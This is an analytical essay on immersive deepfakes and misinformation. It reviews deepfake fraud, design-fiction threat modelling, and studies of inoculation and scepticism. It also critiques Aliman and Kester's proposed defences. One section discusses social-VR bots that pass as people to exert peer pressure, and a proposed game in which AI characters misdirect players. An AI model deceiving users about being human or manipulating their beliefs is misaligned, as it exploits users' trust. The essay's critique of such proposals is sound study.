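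Trump also said that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI", which fairly describes the liar's dividend. His dismissal of the bag footage is a weaker example. He had little to gain by denying routine maintenance, and he may have sincerely doubted the footage, since he said the windows were sealed. On the same day, Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, questioned whether a video of an American military strike was authentic.

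A more recent accusation was too vague to check. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign political leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that he did not identify the images. He may have been right about some of them, but such a general accusation also casts doubt on genuine footage.

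### What the harm threshold leaves out

The observatory procedure selects imagined outcomes by severity and requires them to be plausible, but does not otherwise take their likelihood into account. It can therefore exclude harms that already occur, as it did with impersonation fraud. By 2020, a scammer had obtained about $287,000 with a deepfake video, in addition to the $243,000 theft with a cloned voice. Aliman and colleagues still dropped this cluster because they did not find a plausible lethal version of it. They kept the cluster on flaws in deployed AI, for which they imagined attackers causing fatal crashes among self-driving cars.

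In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million to fraud, roughly a hundred times the theft with the cloned voice, after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. Even this case would fall below the threshold because nobody died. Nobody knows the total cost of such fraud because of the gap in systematic data that Bengio and colleagues describe.

The ratings also depend on who makes them, as Aliman and colleagues acknowledge. They accept suicide as a lethal outcome of sextortion and fake pornography but dropped voice-cloning fraud, although someone who loses their savings to a cloned voice might also become suicidal. They also dropped biased AI, although their examples include inaccurate medical diagnosis, which can kill. Keeping those two clusters would raise the total from eight to ten. The researchers set their own time limit for imagining each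 outcome, so a team that allowed more time could reach a different list from the same incidents.

Aliman and colleagues still wrote guidelines for the clusters they dropped, basing them directly on the recorded incidents instead of fiction. Those for fraud are among the most practical in the paper. They recommend checking something a caller knows or possesses, such as a password or identity card, as well as the caller's face or voice. Coworkers can also agree offline on a test question in private slang, which an impostor would struggle to answer in real time.

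They also deny that the method predicts anything. They follow Popper's argument that a society cannot predict what it will know in the future, which applies equally to the attacks that criminals will invent. This is a good reason not to assign precise probabilities to unknown attacks, but it does not justify leaving out how often known crimes occur. Those frequencies can be estimated at least roughly, and a security team with a limited budget needs to consider them.

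### Whether stories help people find threats

The best available test of design fiction for anticipating attacks is a small pilot. Loureiro-Koechlin, Córdoba-Pachón and colleagues (2022), in *Vision*, invented a health app, GeneVault, that analyses users' genomes and could control medical devices. They asked four security experts to list threats to it and three science fiction enthusiasts to suggest related books and films. They used these to write three one-page stories, each with a cartoon. Postgraduate students with software development experience then listed threats for 20 minutes using a plain description of the app, then for 20 minutes using each story.

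The students found problems that the experts had not mentioned, such as bias against older people, but missed others that the experts had listed, including vulnerabilities in the code and attacks by insiders. Stories therefore seem better suited to finding social harms than technical flaws, and they can supplement expert review but not replace it. This conclusion is tentative because no comparison group spent the same extra hour without stories, so some of the new ideas may have come from having more time.

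The pilot used text and drawings, and did not test whether building an attack in VR would reveal more. Its stories had settings and situations that Aliman and colleagues' brief threat models lack. Writing the stories took so much work that Loureiro-Koechlin and colleagues considered the process impractical for companies. They also found that the students' social concerns needed further work before developers could act on them, and proposed adding a conventional risk assessment to produce a prioritised list. The observatory procedure could use the same step, since a risk assessment normally considers how likely a threat is as well as how much harm it would do.

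## Defenses for people who meet immersive fakes

Security teams that rehearse attacks will still miss some. In *Facing Immersive “Post-Truth” in AIVR?*, Aliman and Kester assume that laws and detection software will miss some fakes too. They ask how people can recover from an immersive falsehood that they have already experienced without knowing it, and sketch four measures for future work:

1. A headset shows viewers how aroused their own bodies are while they watch the news.
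2. Viewers train in VR on a mixture of real news and plausible fakes.
3. Viewers experience scenes that show where false doubts and false memories can lead, possibly with reminders of their own death.
4. Bots in social media or social VR draw attention to criticism and good explanations.

They tested none of these measures. The measures also fit the stated problem loosely, because the first works during viewing and the next two mostly prepare people for later fakes. A viewer who saw a fake shooting in a headset a month ago and still remembers it as real mainly needs a correction. Corrections help, but even after a well-designed correction, people often keep drawing inferences from the false story, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that talking with an AI system weakened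 false beliefs, so a version of the fourth measure might suit this viewer best.

### Showing viewers their own arousal

The arousal display is meant to counter affective realism. In the invented report from a demonstration, a headset with skin sensors could show the viewer's rising pulse as a line at the edge of her view. Aliman and Kester hope this would encourage her to be more critical of what she experiences.

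Some research supports the idea that emotion makes people more gullible. Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, asked 409 people how they felt and then had them rate the accuracy of 20 headlines, half of them fake, on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers estimated that people with the strongest negative emotions rated fake headlines 1.45 points above the minimum, compared with 0.50 for people with the weakest. Emotion made no such difference to real headlines. In four further experiments with 3,884 people, the researchers told some participants to rely on emotion and others on reason. Those told to rely on emotion believed more of the fake news but no more of the real news.

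Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in misinformation studies*, largely failed to find the first of these patterns among 422 people in Austria who judged 24 news items about Covid-19. Arousal, which they estimated from a questionnaire, had no significant effect. However, their participants were mostly left-leaning and well educated, and reported their feelings over the past few days instead of at that moment, so the study does not clearly contradict the pattern. False items made people angrier than real ones did, but the comments people wrote were full of words like "nonsense" and "fake", so many were angry because they had spotted the falsehood. In contrast, the more anxious a false item made people, the more accurate they thought it was. A skin sensor registers arousal in both cases, so the viewer cannot tell from the line on her display whether she is angry or anxious.

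Nguyen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Truth and Trust*, tested whether bodily signals can separate true claims from false ones. They measured the skin conductance and blood flow of 28 people as they judged climate claims. Their best algorithm, which used skin conductance, correctly classified 66% of the claims as true or false. Accuracy fell to 37% when it also had to classify whether the participant believed the claim, which makes four categories. Nguyen and colleagues also describe earlier work in which fake news aroused readers who often failed to recognise it as false. That is the best argument for a display, since it suggests the body sometimes reacts to something the reader has overlooked. But in another study they describe, people who were good at sensing their own bodies reacted more strongly to liars without being any better at identifying them.

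News in a headset raises a problem that short climate claims do not, because genuine footage of police shooting demonstrators should also make a viewer's pulse race. If she has learned to distrust whatever upsets her, she will distrust the most serious true reports. A display of her physiological signals could also make her more likely to believe a report. *Shared User Interfaces of Physiological Data* (2022), a review of systems that show people such signals, found that the displays prompted users to reflect on the causes of their emotions, but that users also treated them as confirmation of what they thought they felt. A viewer who sees her fear confirmed may become surer that there was something to fear. Any display would need a plain reminder that arousal is not evidence for or against the report.

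### Training on fakes

The second measure resembles psychological inoculation, which exposes people to weakened doses of misinformation, or to the techniques behind it, so that they can resist misinformation later. Aliman and Kester's version would use design fictions based on plausible alternatives to real events. For example, a trainee might watch a genuine report of a peaceful march and a fabricated one in which the same march ends in gunfire.

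The nearest large trial used still images. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, recruited 1,200 Americans, gave most of them one of five short lessons, and asked them to judge 15 images, ten of them fake. The results for the 1,112 people they kept in the analysis were:

| Lesson | Fakes identified | Real images accepted |
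|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84% |
| Written tips on common errors | 69% | 83% |
| The same tips with example images | 74% | 80% |
| A game of finding the errors | 66% | 81% |
| Practice on ten images, with feedback | 60% | 84% |
| An explanation of how AI makes images | 64% | 84% |

Only the two sets of tips produced a statistically significant gain in spotting fakes, and after two weeks no lesson did. The practice condition, in which participants saw a mixture of real and fake items and learned which was which, is the most like Aliman and Kester's proposal. It produced no significant gain, so exposure to a mixture is probably not enough, at least in a short session. But the tips that worked pointed to merged fingers and impossible reflections, and improved generators leave fewer such errors. Someone training for flawless fakes would have to learn to check facts outside the headset, such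 as whether any reporter was on the street that day.

The case for doing the training in VR is weak so far. Geissler and colleagues' game was designed to be more engaging than their illustrated tips, but it worked less well. Makransky, Terkildsen and Mayer (2019) had 52 students use a simulation in a headset and on an ordinary screen, and reported the result in their title, *Adding immersive virtual reality to a science lab simulation causes more presence but less learning*. A headset may still have an advantage for teaching people to doubt a vivid experience, rather than teaching them biology, because trainees can feel how convincing a fake is. Experiments have not settled whether immersive fakes plant false memories, but if they do, the training material might too, especially when it consists of altered versions of real events.

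### Showing what doubt can do

The third set of scenes would let people experience the consequences of being fooled, or of doubting something genuine. Aliman and Kester mention the failed coup in Gabon as an example of dangerous doubt. These scenes would usefully balance the second measure by showing trainees who have just learned to suspect everything that suspicion can also do harm.

The suggested reminders of death are harder to defend. Aliman and Kester cite work in which mortality salience, the awareness that one will die, encouraged safer attitudes and behaviour. But the best-known claim about mortality salience is that people who think about their death defend their worldview more fiercely. In the classic experiment, participants wrote about either their own death or watching television, then rated two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticised it. For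 *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues repeated this in 21 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants and found little sign of the effect, though defenders of the theory disputed the analysis. The result is a reason for caution about the whole line of research, although it does not directly refute the claim about safer behaviour. If the classic effect is real, it would also count against the proposal, because people who fiercely defend their worldview are poor critics of fakes that support it.

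### Bots that encourage criticism

Aliman and Kester's last measure is meant to use confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports one's existing beliefs, against itself. Social media feeds already reinforce what users like. In a space where users valued criticism, the same mechanism would reinforce criticism, and bots or non-player characters could direct attention to it. After a report of a shooting at a demonstration, for instance, a bot might ask who else was there. They call the measure "a necessarily incomplete, but principled defense" and expect it to work partly through peer pressure.

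The AI dialogues mentioned above are some evidence that bots can change minds, but participants gained no lasting skill in judging news, so people might need to keep using the bots indefinitely.

That makes the ethics more pressing. Bots that pass as people deceive users about how many of their peers hold a view, as a disinformation campaign does. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Aliman and Kester's own survey of AI risks, which included automated peer pressure among the eight clusters they considered potentially lethal. Someone who asks critical questions because everyone nearby seems to be asking them is conforming, and would presumably conform just as readily if the operator reprogrammed the bots. Whoever runs the space also decides what counts as good criticism, so a government could describe bots that cast doubt on opposition footage in the same terms.

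Operators could reduce these problems by labelling the bots, publishing their instructions and letting users switch them off. A labelled bot that asks a good question is little more objectionable than a teacher who asks one. But it exerts less peer pressure, which was part of how the measure was supposed to work.

### When doubt spreads to true news

All four measures encourage doubt, and people can apply doubt to true reports as easily as to false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises the share of fakes people reject from 60% to 80%, but lowers the share of true items they accept from 80% to 60%. The result depends on how common fakes are:

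| Share of items that are fake | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 5% | 79% | 61% |

In the second row, trained viewers catch ten more fakes per 1,000 items but wrongly reject 190 more true reports. For the training to do more good than harm, catching a fake would have to matter more than 19 times as much as believing a true report. That is conceivable for a fake that could start a riot, but not for most fakes.

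Fakes often make up at least half the items in experiments, but a far smaller share of the news people ordinarily see. Martel and colleagues cite an estimate that fake news made up less than half a percent of what Americans consumed each day, although that was before generators became cheap and good. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, argue that when misinformation is this rare, raising trust in reliable sources does more good than fighting fakes. In an appendix, they use earlier experiments to estimate that people accept about 60% of true news and 30% of fake news. At those rates, a person who saw 1,000 items, 5% of them fake, would wrongly reject 380 true items and wrongly accept 15 fakes.

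The same arithmetic applies to Geissler and colleagues' best result. Their illustrated tips raised detection of fakes by 13 points and lowered acceptance of real images by four. Taken at face value, this means the tips improve overall accuracy only where more than about 23% of images are fake. Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their tests were inconclusive. With the illustrated tips, acceptance of real images could plausibly have fallen by as much as nine points or not at all.

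Researchers disagree about whether inoculation has this side effect. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of two online games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, using signal detection theory, which measures the ability to tell true news from fake separately from a general tendency to answer "false". When the true and fake items were comparable, players became no better at telling them apart and called more of everything false. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) applied the same theory to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people tell true news from fake without making them more sceptical in general. The larger analysis deserves more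 weight, although Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote it, helped develop *Bad News*.

Other common measures may do worse than inoculation. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures reduced false beliefs but also increased scepticism.

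The most promising way round the trade-off is to add a single instruction. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught people the persuasion strategies that recur in false claims, such as appeals to fear, and reminded some of them that a claim using one is not necessarily false. In a trial with 749 Americans, average belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 or 5.09 on a seven-point scale. But the benefit was small. With the full lesson, the gap between ratings of true and false claims grew by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. For claims about unfamiliar topics, it grew by 0.42 points, which was significant.

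Guo and colleagues also gave the lesson to language models. Without the reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash became worse at separating true from false because it rated true claims as less trustworthy. With the reminder, it became better at judging both true and false claims. People in this trial avoided cynicism without the reminder, but it adds only one sentence, and an arousal display would need it more than a lesson about rhetoric does.

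### From deepfake text to a game about scientists

Aliman and Kester returned to training in *VR, Deepfakes and Epistemic Security* (2022). Epistemic security is the protection of a society's ability to create knowledge and reason about it. They proposed VR as a testbed where people could practise protecting that ability against deepfakes, and AI as an aid to creative thinking about threats. Their example was deepfake text, which they thought was underestimated. Text was a sensible choice because it is easy to produce and researchers can test a lesson about it without headsets. Guo and colleagues' trial came close to such a test, since GPT-4o wrote all the false claims in it.

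A year later, in *AI-Related Misdirection Awareness In AIVR*, Aliman and Kester designed a VR game around the psychology of stage magic. Magicians misdirect an audience's perception, memory or reasoning, and AI characters in the game would do the same to players. It has two levels:

- **Imitation.** The player questions two hidden participants and has to find the woman. This follows Alan Turing's original imitation game, in which a machine takes the place of a man who is pretending to be a woman. Aliman and Kester expect that AI may succeed here.
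- **Transformation.** The player visits two rooms, each with three participants, and has to decide which room contains a human scientist. In one, a scientist works with two AI assistants. In the other, an AI plays the scientist, perhaps after training on that person's past work.

The scientist's best strategy in the second level is to create something new, useful and seemingly impossible on the spot. Aliman and Kester believe that AI can imitate anything that can be imitated, but that nobody can imitate the discovery of better explanations. Players would therefore leave the game more confident in their ability to create knowledge.

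This premise looked safer in 2023 than it does now. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026), Anthropic posted a five-page paper on December 2, 2026, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself, apart from the trivial cases. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a transformation with no such part. An AI model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

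The mathematical counterexample would surely meet the second level, which requires a surprising new creation that an evaluator would credit to a scientist. Aliman and Kester could object that a counterexample, unlike relativity, is not an explanatory theory about the world. That distinction is fair, and the result does not show that AI can produce the next relativity. But human scientists would struggle to meet a stricter standard, because hardly any could produce a transformative theory during a game, and few evaluators would recognise one if they did.

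Their definition of the scientist's side offers a deeper reply, because it requires someone who can *consciously* create and understand explanations. On that view, Claude wrote a paper that contains a proof but understood nothing. Even if that is true, the game still fails, because the evaluator sees only what the participants say and do, and can test their understanding only by asking more questions and judging more answers. If an AI answers as well as a scientist, players cannot observe its lack of consciousness, and the second level repeats the first. Players could still learn that the quality of an idea does not reveal who produced it, but that is the opposite of the intended lesson.

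Aliman took the argument further in a later paper, *Epistemic Doom In The Deepfake Era*, which Aliman describes as an art project. The danger it describes is that humanity sabotages itself by overrating algorithms and underrating its own capacity for knowledge. Aliman lists 16 claims of impossibility from various fields, including that present-day AI cannot create new scientific theories, and states that nobody has refuted any of them. Aliman argues that anyone who wants to announce a superintelligence should first build a candidate and offer a better theory of intelligence, consciousness and creativity.

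Several of the paper's warnings remain valid without its impossibility claims. Exaggerated announcements could inflame international conflict, reliance on fast but slightly unreliable systems could kill people, and fascination with machines could distract defenders from the humans who misuse them. The demand for a better theory is less reasonable for the narrower claim about science, because one AI system that created a new scientific theory would refute that claim, even if nobody could explain how the system did it. Aliman also mentions underestimating AI, mainly as an overreaction to hype. For someone preparing for immersive fakes, underestimating AI is probably more dangerous than overestimating it, because a defender who is sure that AI cannot produce original science will not look for a forger who uses AI to produce it.
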